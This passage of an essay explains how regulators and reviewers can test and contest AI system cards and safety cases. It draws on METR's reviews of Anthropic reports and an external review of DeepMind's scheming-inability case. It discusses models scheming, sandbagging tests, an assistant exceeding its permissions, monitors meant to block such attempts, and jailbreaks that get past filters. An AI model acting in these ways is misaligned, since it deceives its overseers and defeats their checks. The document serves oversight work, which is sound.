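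Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card*, gave non-experts model cards of different lengths. As Bogucka and colleagues summarise the results, readers considered the short card more understandable than the longer ones, but it slightly lowered their trust in the AI. Neither result shows whether readers drew the right conclusions from the cards. Hugging Face, which hosts models and their cards, ran its own user study to check the layout of its template and learn which sections mattered most to different kinds of readers. This helps in deciding what to put first, but readers can value a section highly and still misread it.

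These studies used short documents about fairly simple systems. A search of the preprint server arXiv for papers from June 2025 onwards found no experiment that tested regulators on a frontier developer's system card. Such a test may exist elsewhere, or an agency may have run one without publishing it. Gilbert, Adler and colleagues, who include an employee of Germany's Federal Network Agency, argue that designers should improve model cards for medical AI through user testing. Reuel and colleagues report that their interviewees liked Evaluation Cards, and one called the time saved "huge", but a systematic usability study is still only planned.

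### A test for a system card

A regulator or a large customer could run a test itself. It should base the questions on the decision its readers have to make. At the water company, the decision is whether the AI assistant can plan maintenance unattended for days at a time. Suppose the following facts are on different pages of the card. Testers ran 500 ten-minute scenarios, each built to tempt the assistant into exceeding its permissions, and it did so in 10 of them. The card doesn't list which safeguards the testers left on.

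| What the question tests | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | In how many scenarios did the assistant exceed its permissions? | 10 |
| Knowing what a figure measures | The 2% is a share of (a) ordinary jobs, (b) scenarios built to tempt the assistant, (c) the assistant's actions, (d) customers affected | b |
| Drawing an inference | In jobs lasting three days, the assistant will overstep (a) 2% of the time, (b) more often, (c) less often, (d) at a rate these results do not show | d |
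| Noticing an omission | During the tests, the safeguards were (a) the same as in the product, (b) weaker, (c) switched off, (d) not stated | d |
| Making a decision | Would you approve the assistant for three days of unattended work? Which evidence decided it? | Any decision whose reasons take account of the ten-minute limit |
| Forming an objection | Write one question to the developer whose answer could change your decision | For example, "How often does it overstep in tasks that last a day or more?" |

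Option (b) in the third question is meant to catch readers who are too suspicious. The test should also ask about details that the card does state, with "not stated" as one of the wrong answers. Otherwise, readers will learn to always choose "not stated".

Real cards contain plenty of material for test questions. A reader of the Mythos 5.2 card could find both the 3.1% sandbox figure and the model's greater suspicion of being tested without connecting them. A good test would be to ask readers for one reason, based on Anthropic's own findings, why the rate in real use might be higher than 3.1%.

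At least two specialists who don't work for the developer should write the answer key. Each should answer every question independently, and the organisers should rewrite or drop any question on which they disagree. They should expect some disagreement. Schwarz describes an audit of a machine-learning project on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which used 30 questions about how well the project had dealt with various issues. Agreement between auditors reached a kappa of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If auditors differ that much about a single project, a developer shouldn't be able to use its own conclusion as the answer key.

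Before the main test, a few people should work through the card while thinking aloud, as Crisan and colleagues' participants did. Their mistakes make better wrong answer options than ones the organisers invent. Another small group should answer the questions without seeing the card. If most of them get a question right, it is testing general knowledge or its wording reveals the answer.

For the main test, the organisers assign readers at random to different versions of the card. One group might get the original and the other the same card with a two-page summary. They could also test smaller changes. Bogucka and colleagues cite research showing that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand risks better when the risks are given as counts, such as "3 out of 10", rather than percentages, and as absolute rather than relative rates. One version could therefore give the result as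 "10 of 500 scenarios" and the other as "2%". Readers should have the card open throughout, as they would at work, and have enough time to use it.

The organisers should also ask readers how sure they are of each answer. Confident mistakes do more harm than hesitant ones, because a reader who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague. The organisers should keep the scores for each kind of question separate. An average of 60% could mean that readers found every fact but missed most of the inferences, which would leave them unable to contest the report.

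### Guessing and the number of readers

Some readers will choose the right option by luck. If a share *k* of them know the answer to a four-option question and the rest pick at random, the share who get it right is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Suppose 70% get it right. Then:

*k* = (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.60

So about 60% of readers knew the answer, and the other ten percentage points came from lucky guesses. This assumes that the guessers found all four options equally plausible. If they could rule out two of them, half of their guesses would be right, and only 40% of readers would have known the answer. A tempting wrong option has the opposite effect and can push the score below 25%, which makes the corrected figure negative. In that case the organisers should check whether the card or the question misled people. They should publish the uncorrected scores too, so that others can make different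 assumptions.

The number of readers depends on how large an improvement the organisers want to detect. Suppose 50% of people reading the original card get a question right, and the organisers hope that a new version raises this to 70%. The usual calculation for each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the new version makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% power). The two products in the middle measure how much the results will vary by chance in each group. The test needs about 180 readers in all. Detecting a smaller rise, from 50% to 60%, would take about 770 readers, or 385 in each group.

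Few agencies could spare 180 people whose job is to read system cards. A longer test that compares total scores needs fewer readers, since a total usually varies less by luck than one answer does. If readers' totals had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 17 readers in each group would be enough to detect a rise of 20 points, and about 64 to detect a rise of 10. The total should cover only one kind of question, such as inferences, or it will have the same problem as the misleading average. Organisers can also reduce the number of readers by having each person read two reports, one in each format, as Bogucka and colleagues did. This allows them to compare each reader's two scores, but the two reports must be similarly difficult.

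Members of the public are easier to recruit than regulators, but testing a report on them could underestimate what regulators would understand. In the Impact Assessment Card study, compliance experts and developers wrote better emails than members of the public did. Members of the public are the right people to test if the report is meant for them.

### Reading with an AI assistant

A reader who is short of time may give the whole card to an AI assistant and ask it questions. The Impact Assessment Card study doesn't cover this case. The researchers wanted original answers, so they blocked participants from pasting in text from elsewhere. The test for system cards can cover it by adding a group of people who read with an assistant and a run in which the assistant answers the questions alone. If people with the assistant do no better than the assistant alone, their own reading has added nothing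 to the score. If they do worse, they may be asking it the wrong questions or rejecting its correct answers.

Questions about what the report omits matter most here, because an AI assistant asked which safeguards the testers left on might give a plausible answer that isn't in the card. Readers should therefore have to cite a supporting page for each answer, and the organisers should check it. The organisers should also compare the results of asking for a general summary with those of asking a specific question. A summary that followed the emphasis of Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could leave out the regressions that Simula thought too easy to miss, while a direct question about where the new model is worse might reveal them.

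A customer might use a developer's own assistant to judge that developer's report, so it makes sense to ask another company's assistant the same questions. A regulator that holds a confidential annex may not be allowed to upload it to a commercial service, and the assistant would then have only the public material. Because assistants change often, an agency that relies on one should record which version it tested and repeat the test when the supplier replaces that version.

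## Checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion

Once a reader understands a report's claims, the easiest way to check the evidence is to take one claim at a time and write down four things: the conclusion, the result offered for it, the assumption that connects them, and the result that would have changed the conclusion. Developers usually state the first two. The reader often has to work out the assumption herself, and she may not find any result that would have changed the conclusion.

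| | The water company's assistant | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | It is unlikely to exceed its permissions in normal use | The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low |
| Result | It exceeded them in 10 of 500 scenarios | No one in a survey of 16 staff thought it could soon replace a junior researcher |
| Assumption | Ten-minute tests predict what happens in jobs lasting days | Staff can judge this, and a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't transform research in any field |
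| Result that would have changed the conclusion | Not stated | Not stated |

The last row matters because a test is evidence for a conclusion only if its result could have counted against that conclusion. If the developer would have written "unlikely" whatever the rate, the 500 scenarios are not evidence that the behavior is unlikely. The second column comes from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's review of that report is a detailed public example of this kind of check.

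### The claim about automated research

Models that can do research by themselves might speed up a technical field enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or they might speed up AI itself. In its February report, Anthropic used five pieces of evidence to argue that Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not close to fully automating research, and that the risk was therefore very low.

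Four of the pieces of evidence gave limited support. Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems on average. It scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tests, so those tasks could no longer show its limits. On a second internal set, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, but the model scored 0.613. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace was fairly steady, but had low confidence in this. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of changes to its safety framework that ruling out its threshold for automated research now took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

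The fifth piece of evidence was the survey, in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it work through a task in steps). The report states, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Staff thought the model couldn't manage ambiguous, week-long tasks on its own.

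### METR's objections to the survey

METR read the survey questions, which Anthropic had not published, and found that the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% had to choose the same answer, so even if everyone had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that they thought the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

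Finer options would help only if staff could estimate the chance well. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately. METR was even more doubtful of guesses about what a model could do with better tools, especially from people who had spent little time with the model. Anthropic's own results give some reason for the same doubt. Estimates by 16 staff of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Their jobs differ, but such a wide range suggests that some of them were guessing.

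METR also thought the wording might have encouraged low estimates. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards, and staff read in the first sentence that their answers were a main input to the decision on whether the model had reached that level. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor problem and recommended neutral wording.

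Five of the 16 people initially gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported in the model's system card that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that people might feel pressure to reassure their employer in these conversations. It had seen only summaries of them, but had no reason to think the pressure was strong. Anthropic also didn't ask people who answered "unlikely" to reconsider, so it would have missed anyone who gave that answer because they misread the question.

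One of the five never gave a direct answer, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The report counted the missing answer as a no, when the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer. It also left out the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements in scaffolding. People who doubt that modest improvements would be enough may think large ones would, so the omission made their answers sound slightly stronger than they were.

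### From the survey to the conclusion

Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. One was Anthropic's assumption that models would automate AI research before other fields, which was its basis for treating AI research as an early warning for them. METR thought the assumption was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of how models perform against human experts in each field.

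The other gap is between automating research and speeding it up. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose what to study, research would not be fully automated. METR argued that progress could still accelerate enormously and bring the same dangers. A careful reader could have found this problem in the report itself. Near the end of the section, Anthropic describes the dangerous capability as being able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, but most of the evidence before that point concerns full automation.

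Readers without METR's access could therefore have made several of these objections. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, had already complained that Anthropic could no longer use its normal methods to rule out the threshold and "went forward anyway based on a survey". But nobody could have learned from the published documents that one person hadn't answered the survey or that it had a leading title, so these readers could not have found the factual error.

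### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR had run its own tests of the model, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other details, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. Based only on the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

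A reader who wants to object to a report should separate whether its evidence supports its conclusion from whether the model is safe. It is enough to object that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, without claiming that the model is dangerous. The developer can't fully answer this objection by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong since release. Months of harmless use are good evidence about a model, but the developer didn't have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

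Some models will never have such a record. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 edition of the company's risk report covers Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic plans to use only internally. An outside reviewer of that model won't have reports from the public to rely on, so the developer's own evidence has to be stronger.

The August edition addresses the speed of research more directly. According to Webull's summary, Anthropic believes that AI has made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It is less confident in this judgement because its task-based tests are reaching their limits. It now rates the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February. Nothing in the summary suggests that METR's criticism contributed to the new rating, though it may have.

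### The expected correction

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The first assessed the report as it stood. The second assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest", so it dropped those two objections. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR published both versions in May and advised readers to use the first. In the accompanying post, METR wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and promised another review if the revision materially affected METR's opinions.

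It is unclear whether Anthropic made the change. A search found no corrected edition. Anthropic's log of changes to its safety framework has entries up to 26 May 2026 and lists no correction, though Anthropic might not record corrections to risk reports there. Anyone with a later copy can check Section 3.4 for the sentence that begins "None of the participants".

The correction would make the report more accurate but would not make its argument much stronger. METR reached the same overall judgement in both versions of its review, because 15 answers of "below 50%" are about as weak evidence as 16.

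### What small samples allow

METR regarded the small number of respondents as a minor problem, and a calculation helps to explain why. Suppose the 16 respondents were a random sample of technical staff and none of them thought the model met the threshold. If a share *p* of all staff did think so, the chance of the sample including none of them would be (1 − *p*)¹⁶. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%, so roughly one in six staff could have disagreed without appearing in the sample. A survey of 1,000 people would give a more precise estimate, but it would still measure only how common an opinion is, not whether it is right.

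The same reasoning applies when a developer reports that a model never failed a test. After *n* trials with no failures, the highest failure rate that remains plausible is the one that satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large

| Trials with no failures | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model with no failures in 100 trials could still fail about three times in every 100. That rate might be acceptable for an assistant that drafts letters, but not for one that opens valves a thousand times a day. The estimate also depends on the trials being independent. If testers ran ten scenarios ten times each, and the model behaves in much the same way each time a scenario is repeated, they have learned little more than they would have from running each scenario once.

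When a test produces some successes and some failures, the result is compatible with a range of true success rates. The UK AI Security Institute reported that a model completed one of its cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing hacking ability, in 3 of 10 runs, and later reported 6 of 10. The 95% intervals are about 7% to 65% for the first result and 26% to 88% for the second. If the true rate were 7%, three or more completions in ten runs would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and three or fewer would be equally rare if it were 65%.

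These 20 runs don't establish that the later model is better, let alone twice as capable. If the true success rate had stayed the same and nine of the 20 runs had succeeded overall, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, the institute would need about 40 runs at each stage. The later model may well be better, and other tests may show it.

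These results do establish that a model can complete the range, because one success is enough to show that. Even the bottom of the first interval, 7%, isn't reassuring, because an attacker with that chance of success on each independent attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A small sample can thus be strong evidence that a model can do something but weak evidence that it can't, and most safety claims in these reports have been claims that a model can't.

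A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation. The water company's 10 failures in 500 scenarios give an interval of about 1% to 4% for the failure rate, which is narrow enough for most purposes but applies only to ten-minute scenarios.

### Scores without a stated threshold

METR could at least argue about whether Anthropic had set the right threshold. Developers have often reported scores without saying what score would have worried them. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, made this the main complaint of his 2025 essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The single-claim check is easy to apply to some of his examples.

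| Model and subject | Developer's conclusion | Result it reported | What it didn't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, biology | Close to meaningfully helping novices make known threats, but not there yet | Matched or beat human experts on three of four tests | What result would have shown that it was there |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, biology | Doesn't consistently or completely help with the key stages | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | How humans score, or what would change its mind |
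| OpenAI's Deep Research, hacking | Can't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges | 70% on those challenges | What counts as sufficient |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, hacking | No dangerous capability | "Generally higher" than an earlier model that passed two of three simulated networks | The actual score |

In the first and third rows, the published result seems to count against OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI may have had good reasons for drawing it anyway (for example, hacking challenges are tidier than real networks), but readers can't assess reasons it hasn't given. Stein-Perlman thinks companies could easily explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds.

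A stated threshold also needs a justification. Anthropic ran a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times the 25% scored by people who had only the internet. Anthropic's threshold was 2.8 times, which Stein-Perlman called absurd. The 63% also had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, so even if the 25% were exact, the true ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 3, above or below the threshold. Anthropic didn't need the trial to settle the matter, because it had already given Opus 4 its stronger safeguards.

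Low scores can also result from poor testing. When Google DeepMind recalculated its only test of AI research to allow the model several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman admits that he picked striking examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. Like METR with Opus 4.6, he agrees with the conclusion, in this case that Meta's model was not dangerous at hacking, but rejects the reasoning behind it.

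### When the claim rests on safeguards

During 2025 the leading developers stopped arguing that their most powerful models were unable to help an attacker with biological weapons and began arguing that safeguards would stop an attacker from getting that help. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards. Within months OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

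This makes some of Stein-Perlman's objections less pressing, since a developer that concedes a capability doesn't have to prove its absence. But the reader has more to check. An attacker can try to get dangerous help through the developer's own service, or steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it without filters. The argument works only if the developer blocks both routes.

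On the first route, the reader needs to know how hard people tried to defeat the filters and how far they succeeded. The formula for trials without failures is a poor guide here because attackers learn from one another. If 100 testers fail and the next finds a jailbreak that works on almost any question, everyone she shares it with can use it. The time skilled attackers spent and how fast the developer fixes what they find are therefore more informative than the percentage of prompts blocked.

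She also needs to know where the filters are running. Anthropic explains in its February report that it exempts some vetted users from the filters. Its biological filters were also off for the 133 million contractor chats that The Next Web reported. No tester could have found that gap by attacking the filters, because those chats didn't pass through them.

Some models still depend on the older argument. In February Anthropic kept Claude Haiku 4.5 under lighter protections because it judged the model less capable. Haiku scored 0.76 on one virology task, below the 0.8 threshold for stronger protections. A reader who is satisfied with the filters on Opus 4.6 would still have to check elicitation and sample size for Haiku.

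The second route is harder for outsiders to check, because few of them can test whether a company's computers are secure. But they can read which thieves the company claims to protect against. Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal its models. In May 2025 it changed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders in general from the attackers covered. Before that, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's influence. The current standard could therefore satisfy a customer worried about a criminal gang but not a regulator worried about a disloyal employee.

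The water company's supplier might change its argument in the same way, conceding that the assistant sometimes tries to exceed its permissions but replying that a monitor blocks the attempts. The engineer would then need to ask whether the monitor runs on the company's own installation, how many attempts it missed in testing, and whether anyone responds when it raises an alarm at night. The supplier can also alter or switch off the monitor without changing the model, so she would need it to promise to tell her when it does.

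## Reviewing a complete safety argument from outside

A supplier that relies on a monitor has to defend two claims: that the assistant rarely tries to overstep its limits, and that the monitor blocks the attempts it does make. Both claims can hold in testing even if the system is unsafe. For example, the supplier may have tested the monitor only on kinds of attempt that the assistant no longer makes. Reviewers who check each claim separately can miss this, so they also need to check how the claims fit together and what the supplier has left out.

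### The steps of a review

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, sets out a method for building and examining safety cases. The developer lays out its claims, the evidence for them and the arguments connecting the two, then searches systematically for defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if true, would break a step in the argument. An outside reviewer can follow much the same method.

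| Step | What the reviewer does | For the water company's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | Finds out which decision the argument supports and which risks it covers | It supports three days of unattended planning, but not direct control of valves |
| Harm and system | Fixes how bad an outcome must be to count, and what the argument is about | Loss of supply to 1,000 homes; the model with its monitor, tools and night staff |
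| Routes to harm | Lists the ways the harm could happen | The assistant oversteps, or it carries out a mistaken instruction perfectly |
| Each step | Checks that the evidence supports each claim, and that the claims together support the conclusion | Ten-minute tests don't support a claim about three days |
| Defeaters | Looks for doubts about each claim and checks whether the developer has answered them | Nobody may be on duty when the monitor raises an alarm |
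| Counter-argument | Assembles the best case against the conclusion | A bad maintenance plan can cut off the supply without any breach of permissions |

The reviewer should list the routes to harm before reading the developer's list, because it is hard to think of a missing route after seeing a list that looks complete.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains that an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it targets unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to and including the conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, but the argument no longer gives anyone a reason to believe it. The developer can refute the defeater, or change the system or the argument to remove it. If only a minor doubt remains, the developer can assess the risk and openly accept it.

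Small doubts also add up. If a conclusion needs all of *n* independent claims to be true, and a reader has confidence *c* in each, her confidence in the conclusion is *c*ⁿ. Barrett and colleagues worked this out for a seven-part fragment of an argument about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each part:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

If confidence in each part of the argument is 95%, confidence in the whole is about 70%. Some parts were forecasts, such as whether the company would take its system offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be 99.3% sure of such a forecast. Several different lines of evidence for the same claim might help, since they need not all hold.

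### Appointed opponents

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues worry that this makes them prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that fit existing beliefs. Without being dishonest, a team that expects its model to be harmless might choose an especially hard test and count the model's failure as evidence of safety.

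Barrett and colleagues propose giving the job of finding flaws in a safety case to people who didn't write it. The writers first challenge the case themselves, for example by imagining that it has failed and asking why. The developer then appoints internal challengers who know the subject. Outside reviewers come last, and the developer revises the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where neither lawyer is impartial but their opposite biases roughly cancel out.

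The comparison leaves out the judge, since the developer that writes the safety case usually also decides whether the challengers have shown it to be wrong. The biases are also less likely to cancel out if only one side has seen the evidence. The evidence for appointing opponents is mainly practitioners' reports. In one, outside reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch by accident, and someone involved credited their different mindset. These reports make the proposal plausible but don't show how often opponents find serious faults that the original team would have missed. Bloomfield and Rushby also observe that outside reviewers mostly get involved towards the end, when changes are likely to cost the developer more.

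### DeepMind's argument about scheming

Six people acted as opponents for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Barrett edited the paper and Bloomfield helped to design the review. The reviewers worked mostly from published documents. Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by its main claim before the review began, and could comment on a draft near the end.

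Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind had published the safety case in May 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend, and argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't do this well enough to cause severe harm. The argument involves two abilities. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its own deployment and being able to use them. If *H* stands for severe harm, *S* for the stealth and *A* for the awareness, the argument is:

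1. *H* requires both *S* and *A*.
2. The model lacks *S* or lacks *A*.
3. Therefore the model can't cause *H*.

The logic is valid, and it gives DeepMind some protection against error. If its tests of stealth were worthless, the conclusion could still rest on the tests of awareness. But the argument works only if severe harm requires both abilities, and the reviewers thought that either one might be enough in some circumstances. For example, users could give the relevant information to a model with little awareness of its situation. If either ability is enough, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both, and the reviewers recommended that it argue for this stronger claim. DeepMind had tested for both, so it already had some evidence.

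The reviewers also praised the safety case for being more explicit about its structure and weak points than most public justifications for releasing a model, and they commended DeepMind for making the tests public. This openness made a detailed review possible.

### Undefined harm, unclear deployment

The reviewers' first difficulty was that DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described it as harm serious enough to significantly damage humanity. That description included human extinction but not a self-driving car crash. DeepMind wrote that the exact threshold "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and left it to society. The reviewers replied that society hasn't agreed on a threshold, so a developer has to state which harms its argument covers. Drawing partly on New York's RAISE Act and British government guidance, they defined severe harm as a single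 incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

They had a similar problem with "internal deployment". It could mean use by researchers at DeepMind or use across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. A safety argument needs very different amounts of evidence depending on whether a fault would affect a research tool or software on billions of phones. DeepMind also didn't specify which teams would use the model, what it could access or who would oversee it.

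The main claim in DeepMind's diagram was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text mostly discusses harm through scheming, and the abstract describes the model only as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broader wording deliberately, because it assumed oversight would also stop other kinds of harm. They recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments to cover those other harms.

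The reviewers couldn't establish what the safety case was for. DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that it mattered to the release, but DeepMind also calls this area of work exploratory in its safety framework. The reviewers judged the document by the standards for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it only as research, some of their criticisms, such as that it lacks a formal hazard log, are too harsh. In either case, the document doesn't define "severe harm", so nobody can test the claim that depends on that term.

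### Counterexamples from ordinary software failures

To justify requiring such a high level of stealth, DeepMind claimed that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". It reasoned that if ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, a model under similar supervision would have to be just as skilled to succeed. DeepMind labelled the evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing models with employees.

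The reviewers then looked for cases in which people under normal supervision had caused severe harm. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. In both cases someone changed a powerful system without any stealth, and the usual controls didn't catch the error.

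Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's met the threshold, and one case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen.

The damage to the rest of DeepMind's argument is harder to judge. Both cases were accidents, and very few of the updates companies install become disasters, so DeepMind could reply that causing one on purpose is much harder than these examples suggest. The reviewers could answer that controls that missed an accidental fault might also miss a deliberate one. Neither side has shown how likely that is. DeepMind needed that evidence to support its premise, so its absence counts against the safety case, though it doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

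### Weighing the tests

For each piece of evidence, the reviewers asked how much more likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For evidence *E* and a claim *C*, this is the ratio:

P(*E* | *C*) ÷ P(*E* | not *C*)

Suppose the water company's assistant would overstep in 2% of ten-minute tests whether or not it behaves well on long jobs. Then the ratio for a claim about long jobs is 1, and the test result is no evidence either way. The reviewers gave verbal ratings instead of numbers because they thought the probabilities were too subjective and the tests too similar. They found the exercise useful as a discipline but did not find the ratings directly useful.

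The reviewers rated the tests as moderate evidence that the model lacked the specific skills DeepMind had tested, and as weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. One reason was that the tests overlapped. Nine of DeepMind's 11 situational awareness tests involved the same basic problem, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support.

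Another reason was that DeepMind had mostly tested the model in isolation. The reviewers described a deployed system with 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people in charge, and DeepMind's tests covered only one of them. Some of the routes to harm on the reviewers' list began with an employee giving a system too much access. The model needed neither stealth nor awareness to cause harm that way, so the harm could occur even if DeepMind's conclusions about both were correct.

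The review lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted in its own paper, including that AI systems act faster than people and that economic pressure could weaken oversight. Disclosing weaknesses makes a safety argument easier to contest, but DeepMind neither resolved these ten nor estimated the risk they left. It still concluded that the safety case would hold in the near future.

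### Building a counter-case

The last step is to gather the strongest objections into a separate argument. Bloomfield and Rushby define a countercase strictly, as an argument that the main claim is false. For DeepMind's safety case, that would mean arguing that the model could cause severe harm. The reviewers' three countercases make only the easier argument that DeepMind hadn't justified its conclusion.

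One of the reviewers' concerns was the reliance on tests of behaviour, because a model might deliberately underperform. DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility without ruling it out. The reviewers added that engineers usually want the probability of failure to be around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. No developer can run that many, so developers would also need other kinds of evidence.

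Another counter-case was about human oversight, which DeepMind had described only in general terms. AI systems can produce more work than people can properly review, and people who are tired or hurried tend to trust what they see. The last counter-case was about the organisation. In aviation and nuclear power, a company has to show that it controls changes to its product, employs competent safety staff and gives someone the authority to stop a release. DeepMind's safety case contained test results but no evidence of this kind. The reviewers thought this was true of the whole field, not just DeepMind.

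### The reviewers' recommendations and DeepMind's response

Before the structured work began, each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down initial doubts. Together, these doubts included many of the problems found later, and reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more of them. A regulator with a small staff could therefore learn a lot by having a few experienced people read a safety case separately and compare notes before deciding whether to spend months on it.

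The reviewers estimated that closer contact with DeepMind could have saved them some of the work. They might have rejected the safety case early, asked for the missing definitions and analyses, and resumed when they had them. Instead, they spent time building their own versions of documents that DeepMind may already have had. They recommend that a developer give reviewers:

- the decision the case supports, and the exact system and setting it covers
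- definitions of the harm and of other important terms
- its own analysis of hazards and the risk that remains
- the parts of the argument it considers weakest
- the results that would overturn the conclusion, and the changes that would make it out of date
- full details of the tests, and if possible the ability to run them

They also recommend that the organisation, rather than named employees, sign the case, partly because people find it uncomfortable to criticise colleagues' work or have their own criticised. If a developer must withhold material, it should state that the material exists and explain its role in the argument.

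The reviewers record no reply from DeepMind, so readers can't tell which criticisms the company accepts. Their paper is dated 27 April 2026, almost a year after DeepMind published the safety case and too late to affect the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### METR's ratings of a sabotage report

METR had much more contact with the developer when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, which is separate from the general risk report discussed earlier. Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR received the unredacted report, saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic revised its report during the process, so METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has two versions, one covering the report as of 11 February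 and the other covering the 3 March revision.

METR rated each claim in three ways. The rigour rating measures whether the reasoning supports the claim. The information rating measures whether Anthropic explained the evidence clearly or left ambiguities it could easily have cleared up. The third rating measures whether METR agrees with the claim, taking into account evidence from other sources.

| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
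|---|---|---|---|
| Its training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues in February, sufficient in March | Sufficient | Mostly agreed, then agreed |
| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agreed |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
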